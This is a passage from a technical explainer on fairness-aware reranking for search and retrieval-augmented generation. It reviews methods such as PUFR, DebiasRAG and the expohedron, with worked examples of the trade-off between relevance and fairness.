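Penalising relevant passages improved both relevance and fairness, contrary to the earlier argument. This may be because requiring a smaller margin on some pairs prevents overfitting to the few passages marked relevant, but the experiments don't test this. As the researchers increased the weight of the penalty, however, fairness (NFaiRR) kept rising while relevance (MRR) fell.

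Anyone reproducing the method should check the sign of the bias score. The paper defines the score as a female indicator minus a male one, so a passage that leans male gets a negative score. As printed, the loss would penalise relevant passages that lean female and favour those that lean male. The paper's explanation of the loss makes sense only if the score is never negative.

Other designs put the control inside the ranker. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) describes a ranker with an adjustable weight and reports that lowering this weight slightly reduces ranking performance on MS MARCO.

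### Adjusting scores within their uncertainty

An operator can also leave the ranker untouched and adjust its scores afterwards. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this mainly where the scores leave it uncertain which passage is better. Its method, PUFR, treats each relevance score as the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It raises the score of each fully neutral passage by up to α × σ, lowers the score of each other passage by up to α × σ, and sorts again, keeping the original order within each of the two groups.

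Suppose a gendered passage scores 5.0 and a neutral one 4.5. If σ is 0.3 for both and α is 1, the scores become 4.7 and 4.8, and the passages swap places. If σ is 0.1, they become 4.9 and 4.6, and the order stays the same.

Most rankers output a single score with no σ. Heuss and colleagues estimate it by fitting a normal distribution around the weights of the ranker's last layer, a technique called Laplace approximation. They then draw many versions of that layer and measure how much each passage's score varies. This requires no retraining, but the operator needs access to the ranker's weights.

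They tested PUFR on the 215 questions. The unadjusted ranker had an nDCG of 0.32 over the top 100 passages and a fairness score of 0.858 over the top ten. For each method, they then looked for the highest fairness available within a fixed loss of nDCG:

| Method | Requires training | Fairness with nDCG of at least 0.31 | Fairness with nDCG of at least 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUFR | No | 0.938 | 0.970 |
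| CODER, a ranker trained for neutrality | Yes | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Convex optimisation | No | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| FA\*IR | No | 0.898 | 0.944 |

AdvBert lost too much relevance to qualify for either column. The fairness score is a version of NFaiRR that gives less weight to lower ranks, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above.

The 0.938 is more convincing evidence for PUFR than the 0.970 because it required an α of only 2.5, rather than 7. Uncertainty about relevance can't reasonably justify a shift of seven standard deviations, and Heuss and colleagues find that the method works best with an α up to about 4. At an α of 7, nDCG over the top ten also fell from 0.26 to 0.23.

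The uncertainty estimates may matter less in RAG than in web search. When the researchers moved every score by the same fixed amount instead, the results for the top ten were almost as good. The estimates helped more over the top 100, where they vary more between passages. A fixed bonus for neutral passages may therefore work nearly as well if a generator receives only a few passages. PUFR has little effect when a ranker is confident in a biased order.

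### Asking a language model to judge harm

Word lists are not enough to catch harms such as dangerous medical advice, so another option is to have a language model read the text. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) applies this to social media feeds. The system shows the model two items and asks which is more harmful, and the model may answer "none". An item gains a point each time the model picks it, and the system sorts the feed with the lowest scores first. The prompt can contain the question alone, or add a definition of harm or examples of harmful items.

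They tested the method on simulated feeds of 20 YouTube videos, using text such as descriptions. Most tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. For comparison, they sorted the same feeds with two commercial moderation tools that score each item separately. The results below are for feeds with six harmful videos. In the last column, 1 is the best possible order and 0 is the worst. Each rank counts half as much as the one above it.

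| Method | Average position of first harmful video | Quality of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original order | 2.9 | 0.710 |
| Perspective API | 3.5 | 0.738 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.1 | 0.760 |
| Language model, question only | 5.0 | 0.842 |
| Language model, with definition | 5.4 | 0.850 |
| Language model, with examples | 5.4 | 0.864 |

The language model clearly beat the moderation tools, but a perfect order would put the first harmful video in 15th place. A generator given the top six items from the model's ranking would often get at least one harmful video.

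On a set of toxic comments, however, both moderation tools beat the language model under all three prompts. Oak and colleagues suspect that the Perspective API was trained on that data, since the same organisation released both. Among smaller models, Mistral-7B did better than the moderation tools when given examples. Llama 2 13B did not, and adding the definition of harm lowered its score to 0.631, below that of the original order. Current models probably judge harm better, but comparing every pair among twenty items still takes 190 model calls, or 380 if the system presents each pair in both orders.

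For RAG, the larger gap is that the experiments do not measure relevance, because a feed has no query. The definition of harm also needs rewriting for other uses because it lists "how to" titles as clickbait and game play as addictive. A reranker that used it could demote ordinary instructions that answer the user's question.

### DebiasRAG and its avoid set

DebiasRAG combines relevance with harm in one score and uses vector similarity instead of a model's judgement. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, designed it for operators who have examples of biased text but no collection of fair documents and no means to retrain the generator. It works as follows:

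1. Before any query arrives, the operator builds an avoid set. Chu and colleagues use prompts from an earlier method, which searches for wordings that make a language model's completions differ most between demographic groups. They also take questions from tests of bias, such as StereoSet.
2. For each query, the system retrieves the avoid-set texts most similar to it.
3. It turns these into counter-texts by swapping words according to a list of pairs, such as gendered terms or professions. It then rewrites each result to read fluently.
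4. It retrieves ordinary passages as usual and adds the counter-texts to the candidate pool.
5. It discards every candidate whose similarity to any of the retrieved avoid-set texts exceeds a cut-off.
6. It gives each remaining candidate a relevance score, which is its similarity to the query, and a distance score, which is 1 minus its highest similarity to the retrieved avoid-set texts.
7. It rescales both scores within the pool, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
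8. It adds the two rescaled scores, using weights that sum to 1, and passes the top candidates to the generator.

Steps 3 and 5 seem to work against each other. A counter-text may differ from its source by only a word or two, so their vectors are likely to be close. The cut-off can then remove the counter-text. Even if it survives, it will tend to get a low distance score.

### How rescaling changes the order

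Take three passages, with a relevance weight of 0.7 and a cut-off too high to remove any of them:

| Passage | Similarity to query | Highest similarity to avoid set | Distance score | Rescaled relevance | Rescaled distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

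A comes first despite being close to the avoid set. Now suppose the retriever also returns passage D, which is almost irrelevant:

| Passage | Similarity to query | Highest similarity to avoid set | Distance score | Rescaled relevance | Rescaled distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.775 |
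| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.150 |

B now beats A, although neither passage has changed. D widens the range of relevance scores from 0.4 to 0.8, which halves the rescaled relevance gap between A and B, while the range of distance scores stays the same. To win, A now needs a relevance weight above about 0.77, up from 0.625 in the first pool.

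The effect of a weight therefore depends on the worst passages the retriever returns. Retrieving 50 candidates instead of 20 could change the top result even if all 30 extra passages are useless. Without rescaling, D would make no difference, and B would lead A by 0.70 to 0.69 in both pools. But a raw score that barely varies has little influence at any moderate weight. An operator can avoid both problems by rescaling with fixed limits taken from a large sample of past queries.

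DebiasRAG also updates its weights while it runs. For each query, it adds the two rescaled scores with equal weight, rescales the sums and converts them into target probabilities. It converts its weighted totals into probabilities in the same way. A gradient step then adjusts the weights to bring these probabilities closer to the targets.

This update cannot determine how much relevance to give up, because both scores already count equally in the target. In the four-passage example, repeated updates would gradually move the relevance weight from 0.7 to about 0.45, even if an operator had chosen 0.7 deliberately. To keep that setting, the operator could fix the weights or build the preferred balance into the target.

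### What embedding distance misses

The distance score also penalises text close to a stereotype, whether or not that text is harmful. Embedding similarity depends heavily on topic and vocabulary, so a claim and its denial can lie close together, as in the earlier rent control example. If the avoid set contains "women are bad at maths", DebiasRAG could discard a passage that rebuts this claim, even though it may be the best one for a reader who asks whether the claim is true. A passage that expresses contempt in new words, or for a group the avoid set doesn't cover, may lie far from the set and get a high score.

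The way DebiasRAG selects avoid-set texts makes this worse. It picks the texts most similar to the query, so they share a topic with the relevant passages. With cosine similarity, if a passage and an avoid-set text each have a similarity of 0.9 to the query, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. The passage's distance score can then be no higher than 0.38, however fair its content. Passages on other subjects can score much higher, so the method partly rewards passages for being off topic.

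Before using an avoid set, an operator can check how serious this problem is with pairs of passages on the same topics, one asserting a stereotype and one rebutting it. If the rebuttals don't get clearly higher distance scores, the score mostly measures topic. The operator could then use distance only to flag suspicious passages and have a language model read those few, which would take far less computation than comparing every pair. Language models can also misjudge quotation and irony, but they at least process the words that separate a claim from its denial.

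### DebiasRAG's results

Chu and colleagues tested the method on several models, including Llama 3 8B. StereoSet gives a model a context and three continuations: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language-modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. CrowS-Pairs, a separate test, compares pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped word. The StereoSet rows below cover its gender questions:

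| Measure | Ideal | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | DebiasRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype score | 50 | 57.70 | 58.93 | 53.85 |
| Language-modelling score | 100 | 99.59 | 92.56 | 92.15 |
| Both combined | 100 | 84.30 | 76.03 | 85.05 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 40.08 | 41.01 | 41.73 |

Ordinary RAG, using passages from a small Wikipedia collection, made the model slightly more stereotyped and much worse at choosing meaningful continuations. DebiasRAG removed more than half of the excess in the stereotype score, with little further loss in language modelling. It is therefore a clear improvement on ordinary RAG for an operator who needs retrieval anyway, but its combined score was less than one point higher than the score without retrieval.

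StereoSet is not an independent test here because it supplies material for the avoid set, and Chu and colleagues tune the weights on randomly chosen StereoSet questions. Most of the gain doesn't come from tuning. In a run without the Wikipedia passages, the stereotype score fell from 57.7 to 54.3 before tuning and to 53.4 after it. The avoid set is the greater concern because the system may be retrieving and rewriting text that closely resembles the test questions.

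DebiasRAG's CrowS-Pairs score was only 0.72 points closer to 50 than ordinary RAG's. The two tests also show bias in opposite directions. A CrowS-Pairs score of 40 means the model already prefers the less stereotyped sentence more often, so a score closer to 50 on this test reflects slightly more stereotyping.

Plain prompting, a simpler method, may also do as well as DebiasRAG. Chu and colleagues report the percentage of bias on five tests for BB3-175B, an older and much larger model. The two methods were within 0.3 points of each other on three tests. On the other two, prompting reduced bias from 29.7% to 19.5% and from 79.2% to 72.1%, while DebiasRAG increased it to 33.9% and 96.7%. DebiasRAG is also slower. With Llama 3 8B, it took 2.4 times as long to respond as the model did without retrieval, while ordinary RAG took 1.2 times as long.

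The sample outputs suggest that a better stereotype score doesn't always mean a better answer. Llama 3 originally continued "My mother came into the house" with "She started cooking and cleaning". With DebiasRAG, it wrote "She started drinking beer and playing pool", which avoids the stereotype but is just as arbitrary. In another example, about a schoolboy with a lot of books to carry home, the original continuation had him looking after his baby sister. That already went against the stereotype, but DebiasRAG replaced it with "He is very studious."

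## How much relevance is lost when fairness is added after retrieval?

The loss depends mainly on how much less relevant the promoted passages are than the ones they displace. In the six-passage example, giving groups A and B equal exposure lowers DCG by 0.4%. If group B's passages had relevance 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 instead of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, the loss would be 6.2%.

### The price of a swap

Suppose a passage with relevance u₁ holds a rank with weight v₁, and a less relevant passage, u₂, holds a lower rank with weight v₂. Together they contribute u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ to DCG. After a swap they contribute u₂v₁ + u₁v₂. Subtracting gives the loss:

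(u₁ − u₂) × (v₁ − v₂)

Swapping two passages in a sorted list reduces exposure-weighted relevance by the difference in their relevance times the difference in their exposure weights. Swapping A1 and B1, at ranks 1 and 4, reduces it by 0.03 × 0.569 = 0.017. If B1 had relevance 0.50, the same swap would reduce it by 0.171.

The second factor, the difference in rank weights, is also the amount of exposure transferred. The relevance lost per unit of exposure therefore equals the relevance difference between the two passages, whatever their ranks. Swapping ranks 9 and 10 loses very little relevance because their weights differ by only 0.012, but it also transfers very little exposure. An operator can reduce the loss per unit of exposure by swapping passages of more similar relevance, but not by choosing lower ranks.

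Group A has a total exposure of 2.131 in the sorted list and 1.652 under an equal split, so parity requires moving 0.479. Multiplying this by the average relevance difference of 0.03 gives an estimated relevance loss of 0.014. The actual loss is lower, at 0.011, because the alternating lists also put each group's best passage in the top two ranks.

| Mean relevance, A / B | Exposure moved | DCG, sorted | DCG, parity | Loss | Share of the largest possible loss |
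| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.479 | 2.581 | 2.570 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.479 | 2.264 | 2.124 | 6.2% | 47% |

The last column compares each loss with the loss from the worst possible order. The losses look small as percentages of DCG partly because even a reversed list keeps most of its DCG.

Adding fairness therefore loses little relevance when the groups are similarly relevant, or when the sorted list is already close to the target and little exposure has to move. But Singh and Joachims point out that if one group contains all the relevant documents and the other grows without limit, a list's usefulness under demographic parity approaches zero.

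These calculations assume the relevance scores are accurate. Suppose group B's true mean relevance is 0.76, but a biased scorer estimates it at 0.49. The operator would measure a 6.2% loss in relevance, while the actual loss for readers would be only 0.4%.

The amount of relevance lost also depends on whether every list has to be fair or only the total exposure across lists. If half the readers find group A's passages more relevant and the other half prefer group B's, sorting by relevance for each reader can equalise total exposure without losing any relevance. Requiring parity within each list would then make the results worse for readers without giving either group more exposure. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that such cases exist.

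### The relevance-fairness frontier

A ranking is on the relevance-fairness frontier if no other ranking improves one of the two measures without worsening the other. For the six passages, let unfairness be the difference between the groups' mean exposures. The frontier then runs through four points:

| Ranking | Exposure gap | DCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1-A2-A3-B1-B2-B3 | 0.319 | 2.5812 |
| A1-A2-B1-A3-B2-B3 | 0.273 | 2.5805 |
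| A1-B1-A2-B2-A3-B3 | 0.156 | 2.5770 |
| Equal mixture of the two alternating lists | 0 | 2.5700 |

Random mixtures of neighbouring rows give the trade-offs in between. Shifting one unit of exposure lowers DCG by 0.01 from the first row to the second, 0.02 from the second to the third, and 0.03 from the third to the fourth, because the swaps that lose the least relevance come first. Halving the exposure gap lowers DCG by 0.16%, and closing the other half lowers it by another 0.27%.

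An operator can choose a point on the frontier with a weighted sum or with a constraint. The weighted sum maximises

relevance − λ × unfairness

where λ sets the price the operator will pay for fairness. A constraint fixes one measure and optimises the other. Singh and Joachims fix the exposure ratio and maximise DCG, while Biega and colleagues fix a minimum nDCG and minimise unfairness. A designer can loosen an exact constraint by adding a tolerance, such as an exposure gap of at most 0.05.

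A parity constraint applies to every query regardless of how much relevance is lost, so it reduces relevance by 0.4% in the first example above and 6.2% in the second. A weighted sum that accepts a loss of up to 0.10 per unit of exposure would equalise the groups in the first example but leave the second list sorted by relevance. A constraint suits an operator who owes sources a definite share of exposure, while a weighted sum suits one who wants as much fairness as possible for little loss of relevance. A minimum nDCG is often the easiest rule to explain, because people can understand "lose at most 1%" without knowing what λ is.

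A weighted sum can also miss part of the frontier, because it reaches only points on the convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if stretched around the frontier and across its dents (Wei and Niethammer, 2020, *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*). If a system must always show the same order, A1-A2-B1-B2-B3-A3 has an exposure gap of 0.223 and a DCG of 2.5787, and no other fixed order does at least as well on both. It is the best choice with a tolerance of 0.23, but no value of λ selects it, because A1-A2-B1-A3-B2-B3 scores higher at low values and the alternating list scores higher at high values.

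Randomising between those two competitors removes this dent. Showing them 57% and 43% of the time gives the same exposure gap and a slightly higher DCG of 2.5790. When the measures are DCG and expected exposure, stochastic rankings have no dents, so a weighted sum works fairly well. However, all points on a straight stretch of the frontier tie at one value of λ, and a small change in λ near that value makes the system jump from one end of the stretch to the other.

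Wei and Niethammer recommend a different formula for frontiers that are not convex. It multiplies each measure's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight, then minimises the larger of the two results. Each point on the frontier can be reached with some choice of weights. The method can also return a point where one measure could still improve without worsening the other, and evenly spaced weights tend to produce clumps of similar solutions. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a version of this formula to find decision policies that a weighted sum misses.

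### Why a score for each passage is not enough

The six-passage example suggests why it is difficult to train one scorer for both relevance and fairness and then sort by its output. Adding 0.03 to the score of every passage in group B makes each tie with its counterpart in A, and breaking the ties at random equalises expected exposure. When B's mean relevance is 0.49, the necessary bonus is 0.30. The right bonus depends on what else is in the pool, which a scorer that judges passages one at a time can't take into account.

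Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, turn this into a theorem. They call a pair of relevance and unfairness measures *scorable* if, for every collection of documents and every way of drawing queries' candidates at random from it, some scoring function achieves the best average value of

α × relevance − (1 − α) × unfairness

when the system sorts by score. The function may use each document's true relevance and group, and the designer may tailor it to the distribution of candidates. This represents unlimited training data. But the function must be fixed before the query arrives. Their unfairness measure is the difference between the groups in exposure times relevance, averaged over each group's documents.

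Their Theorem 1 shows that these measures are not scorable for any α below 1, under DCG weights and many others. The counterexample uses equally relevant documents, half from group A and half from group B. A scorer that uses only relevance and group can only put all of A first or all of B first.

With three passages of relevance 1, the rank weights are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. If the pool has one passage from A and two from B, the options are:

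- A first: 1 − (0.631 + 0.5)/2 = 0.435
- B first: (1 + 0.631)/2 − 0.5 = 0.315

The larger group should go first, so A leads when the pool has two passages from A and one from B, and B leads when the counts are reversed. Both kinds of pool occur, so either scorer is wrong on some queries. A reranker that examines the whole pool can do better by placing the lone passage in the middle, which lowers the gap to 0.119. Over random pools of three, average unfairness is 0.281 for the best scorer and 0.089 for the best reranker, with identical relevance.

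In simulations with nine passages, the gap between the best scorer and the best ranking narrowed as the groups differed more in relevance, because relevance then determined the order.

Theorem 2 extends the result to random scores, including Plackett-Luce sampling. Because each document's score is drawn independently, one whole group sometimes outranks the other by chance. A second ranker could produce the same rankings, but swap the order of the two groups whenever this happens and the swap is fairer. It would have the same relevance and lower average unfairness, so the random ranker is not optimal.

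This proof measures each list's unfairness and then averages the results. If an operator instead averages exposure over many draws before measuring unfairness, as Singh and Joachims do, the counterexample fails because giving every document the same random score distribution would equalise the groups' expected exposure. Theorem 2 therefore matters most to operators who want each list to be fair.

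Scoring can also fall short when the system balances groups across queries. In one simulation, sorting by relevance gave a utility of 13.36 and an unfairness of 0.45. The best scorer with zero unfairness had a utility of 11.75, a loss of 12%. Choosing an order separately for each pool removed the unfairness with a utility of 13.21, a loss of 1.1%. This method is not quite optimal, since it does slightly worse than the best scorer at two values of α.

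### Searching for a better list

Singh and colleagues test two rerankers that account for the passages already ranked. The greedy one sorts each group by relevance. At each rank, it tries the best remaining passage from each group and keeps the one that gives the partial list the best trade-off between relevance and fairness. This is fast, but an early choice can rule out a better list later.

Beam search keeps several partial lists instead of one. At each rank it extends every list with the best remaining passage from each group, then discards all but the best few. Singh and colleagues got their best results with four lists. Both methods add little computation once the relevance scores are available.

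The first test of the methods used simulated queries with eight documents, few enough to check all 40,320 orders. The documents had relevance levels from 1 to 5, alternating between the two groups. A trained Plackett-Luce model did no better than the best fixed scorer, and both fell well short of the best possible trade-offs. Greedy reranking came close to the optimum when relevance had more than half the weight. Beam search also stayed close when fairness had more weight.

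The second test ranked groups of ten people from the COMPAS data by predicted risk of violence, with race as the protected attribute. Beam search matched or beat the Plackett-Luce model on both measures when α was at least 0.2. Below 0.2, Plackett-Luce reduced unfairness but also reduced relevance.

The COMPAS result is weaker evidence against scoring than the simulation is. The rerankers used relevance estimates from gradient boosting, a flexible method, while the Plackett-Luce model was linear, so some of the rerankers' advantage may come from better relevance estimates. On film ratings, the rerankers did only about as well as Plackett-Luce when they also used a linear model, but did better with gradient boosting. On German credit data, however, they did better with a simple logistic model. Searching over lists seems to help if the relevance estimates are good enough.

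### When sorting is enough

The theorem does not apply to every kind of fairness. Distance from an avoid set is a property of each passage, so a list's total distance can be a sum over ranks, just like DCG. If a passage has relevance u and distance score s, the weighted objective is

Σ (rank weight × [λu + (1 − λ)s])

The swap formula applies to the combined score in brackets. If a passage with a lower combined score is ranked above one with a higher score, swapping them improves the total. Sorting by the combined score therefore gives the best list for that λ without a search. This also holds for the neutrality scores that count gendered words.

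Group balance and diversity depend on the whole list. The value of another passage from group B depends on how many group B passages are already near the top, and a passage is redundant only if a similar one ranks above it. An operator who wants to limit harmful content and also balance groups can include the penalty for harmful content in each passage's score, then use greedy or beam search for the balancing.

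If the operator sets a minimum total distance instead of a weight, the best fixed list may again be one that no value of λ produces. Sorting is then fast but only approximate.

### Computing the frontier exactly

The linear program for sharing exposure finds one point on the frontier at a time. In *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022) use geometry to find the whole frontier. They treat an ordering of n passages as a point whose n coordinates are the passages' exposures. The expohedron is the shape whose corners are the points for all possible orderings. The points in this shape represent all mixtures of orderings, and therefore every achievable division of exposure. For three passages, it is a flat hexagon.

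A division of exposure among n passages is achievable if the exposures add up to the total of all the rank weights and, for every k, the k least exposed passages together receive at least the total weight of the k lowest ranks.

The procedure for tracing the frontier is:

1. Start at the target exposures, such as shares proportional to relevance.
2. Move in the direction that raises DCG fastest, which is towards the more relevant passages.
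3. On reaching a face of the solid, continue along it in the best direction that the face allows.
4. Stop at the corner that represents the list sorted by relevance.

This works because unfairness is the straight-line distance from the target. Kletti and colleagues illustrate it with relevance values of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. With DCG weights, the path has two straight segments:

| Point on the frontier | Exposures, least to most relevant | Distance from target | nDCG |
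| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional shares | 0.651, 0.710, 0.770 | 0 | 0.985 |
| Least relevant passage always last | 0.500, 0.710, 0.921 | 0.214 | 0.997 |
| Sorted by relevance | 0.500, 0.631, 1.000 | 0.287 | 1.000 |

Starting from the sorted list, the first 0.3% of nDCG removes a quarter of the unfairness. Removing the rest costs another 1.2%.

For n passages, the number of steps grows roughly as n² log n. Any point on the frontier needs a mixture of at most n orderings, while the table of probabilities can need up to (n − 1)² + 1. For 100 passages, the maximum is 100 orderings instead of 9,802.

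Kletti and colleagues also replace the random draw with a schedule that spreads the orderings evenly over time. If two orderings should appear equally often, ten random draws will show each exactly five times only about a quarter of the time, whereas alternating between them always will. In their tests, scheduling brought exposure to its target faster than random sampling did.

On academic search queries from TREC 2020, the method took 0.16 seconds on average to compute the frontier and deliver 1,000 rankings, while the linear program and its decomposition took 2.39 seconds. On MSLR, a web search dataset, the times were 0.56 and 31.4 seconds. Plackett-Luce sampling was even faster, but its results were far from the frontier except where it barely changed the relevance order.

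A much simpler method, the "controller", produced results nearly indistinguishable from the exact frontier. It tracks how far each passage's exposure falls short of its target, adds a bonus proportional to the shortfall to the passage's relevance score, and sorts again. It updates these bonuses after every ranking, which a fixed scorer can't do. It isn't guaranteed to come this close every time, but it seems a sensible first choice for a system that repeatedly ranks the same items.

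*Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) extends the geometry to groups. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) extends it to readers whose attention to a result depends on the results above it. The computation this requires grows with n³.

### Losses in published tests

Measured losses range from under 1% to about a quarter:

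| Study | Data | Change in fairness | Loss of DCG or nDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and Joachims | Six job applicants | Equal group exposure | 0.4% |
| Zehlike and colleagues | COMPAS, top 1,000 | Protected group's share: 25% to 46% | 1.4% |
| Ekstrand and colleagues, 2021 winner against a relevance-only run | Wikipedia articles | AWRF: 0.656 to 0.830 | 2% |
| Heuss and colleagues, PUFR | 215 web search questions | Neutrality: 0.858 to 0.938 | Up to 3% |
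| Rekabsaz and colleagues, fairest AdvBert | The same 215 questions | Neutrality: 0.854 to 0.931 | 22% |
| Heuss and colleagues, FELIX | Academic search | Error in each paper's exposure: 7.22 to 6.22 | 25% |

PUFR lost little relevance, which suggests that much of AdvBert's loss was avoidable, although the two studies are only roughly comparable. A large loss may therefore mean that a better method could achieve the same fairness with less loss, not that fairness itself requires it. FELIX had a harder task than the group methods because its constraint applied to individual papers.

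*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad method or a hard task. It computes the best trade-offs between fairness and relevance that a dataset allows, then measures how far each system is from a chosen one. A system that loses a lot of relevance can still score well if the dataset allows nothing better.

*The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on seven datasets of games, shopping and advertising, with every method tuned to keep at least 99% of the original nDCG. On the games data with ten-item lists, the score for the worst-off fifth of groups ranged from 0.026 with the worst method to 0.075 with the best, an almost threefold difference under the same limit on lost relevance. The order of the existing methods also changed considerably between datasets and base models.

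ManifoldRank, tested by its own developers, had the best fairness in 41 of 42 comparisons. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of groups that have already done well. The penalty is larger for users whose relevance scores are spread over many items and smaller for users with a few items that stand out. This fits the swap formula, since moving exposure loses less relevance when scores are close.

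Xu and colleagues calculate nDCG from the base model's own scores, so the original list is perfect by definition. A loss within the 1% limit therefore shows that the new list still agrees with the model, but not that users were equally satisfied. Their main comparison also omits the unadjusted list, so it doesn't show how much fairness improved for that loss. LinkedIn's live experiment, in which message counts changed by no more than 1%, is better evidence about users.

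### More relevance without less balance

A system that is far from the best achievable trade-off between relevance and fairness can improve relevance without losing fairness. When Samuel and colleagues compared six rerankers, fairness (AWRF) hardly changed while relevance (nDCG) varied widely. For example, RankZephyr, a language-model reranker that doesn't write out its reasoning, raised the nDCG of a keyword search from 0.247 to 0.567, while AWRF fell from 0.338 to 0.333.

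An operator with a weak reranker could therefore gain much more relevance by upgrading it than they would lose under most group fairness rules. But these results don't measure how much relevance is lost by adding fairness, because nobody had trained or prompted any of the six rerankers to give up relevance for balance.

To separate fairness from relevance, Samuel and colleagues gave six rerankers an input list built from the relevance judgements, with an AWRF of 0.352. Five of the six reached an nDCG of at least 0.92, and all six had an AWRF between 0.345 and 0.353. The rerankers did not improve the mix of groups, even with plenty of relevant articles to choose from.

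The researchers also find that reasoning rerankers are slightly fairer on individual attributes, but the difference may only reflect higher relevance. For gender, the reasoning reranker ReasonRank scored 0.926 and the non-reasoning RankZephyr scored 0.901. That score multiplies AWRF, which measures fairness, by nDCG, which measures relevance and was 1.000 for ReasonRank and 0.972 for RankZephyr. Dividing by nDCG gives an AWRF of about 0.926 for ReasonRank and 0.927 for RankZephyr.

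## What does fair exposure mean when a language model reads the passages?

In RAG, a source's exposure depends mainly on whether its passage is among the top k that the system puts in the prompt. Unlike a person scanning a list, a generator processes all k passages together and none of the rest. The user sees only an answer, perhaps with a few citations.

*Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025) therefore gives each of the top k passages an exposure of 1 and every other passage 0. With k = 4, an order of the six passages that starts A1-B1-A2-B2 gives both groups a mean exposure of 0.667. A fixed order can now give the groups equal exposure, which was impossible with the DCG weights. But A3 and B3 never reach the generator, so fairness to individual passages still requires the system to vary the list.

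### Does position in the prompt matter?

This model treats all k places as equal, which is only roughly true. *Attention Basin* (2025) reports that language models give more attention to the start and end of a block of passages than to the middle. The effect on answers is small in recent large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. Averaged over four languages, the gap between the best and worst positions was 8.0 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Earlier research found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Position mattered even less when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering.

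Passage order also matters little with realistic search results. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave generators the top five retrieved passages in ranked, reversed or random order. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 74.3%, 74.4% and 74.6% respectively. They attribute this to retrievers also ranking misleading passages highly, which means a favourable position helps good and bad passages alike. With dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one top-ten passage that lacked the answer but had at least an 80% chance of leading the generator to attempt one.

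These tests measure whether the generator finds a correct answer, whereas fair exposure often concerns a choice between several good sources. Position may matter more for that choice. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 8.1 points with the position of the correct option when it answered directly, and by 1.5 points when prompted to reason step by step. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that the influence of each position differs between models and shrinks as k grows. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a capable generator, but if its answers name only three of ten equally good sources, the operator should test whether the selection depends on their order.

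### Usefulness instead of relevance

Kim and Diaz also judge whether a passage deserves exposure by its usefulness to the generator, not by human assessments of its relevance to the query, because a generator may gain nothing from a relevant passage. They have the generator answer each question alone, then again with a single passage, and score both answers against a reference. A passage counts as useful if it raises the score, for example from 0.30 to 0.42. A relevant passage that only repeats what the generator already produces leaves the score unchanged, so it counts as useless.

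The same passage can therefore be useful to one generator but not to another. A publisher could lose its claim to exposure when the operator switches models, even if its page hasn't changed. The definition may also penalise sources whose content the model learned in training, since retrieving them adds little. Because the test uses one passage at a time, it misses passages that help only in combination, a limitation that Kim and Diaz acknowledge.

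### Rotating the passages

The experiment used LaMP, a benchmark of seven personalisation tasks in which the system retrieves items such as papers or news articles from a user's history. The researchers combined each of three retrievers with each of four generators to make twelve RAG models. For each question, they drew 100 rankings by Plackett-Luce sampling, gave the generator the top five items from each, and averaged the scores of the resulting answers.

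To control the randomness, Kim and Diaz rescale retrieval scores to between 1 and 2, raise them to the power α, and make each item's chance of selection proportional to the exponential of the result. At α = 1, the highest-scoring item is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as the lowest. At α = 2 it is 20 times as likely, and at α = 4 more than three million times. At α = 8, the system often returns the same five items every time.

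One measure of unfairness is disparity, the sum of the items' squared expected exposures divided by five. If the same five items always fill the top five places, disparity is 1. If the places rotate evenly among ten items, each has an expected exposure of 0.5, and disparity is 10 × 0.5² / 5 = 0.5. In general, an even rotation among n items gives a disparity of 5/n, so the score falls as more items share the places.

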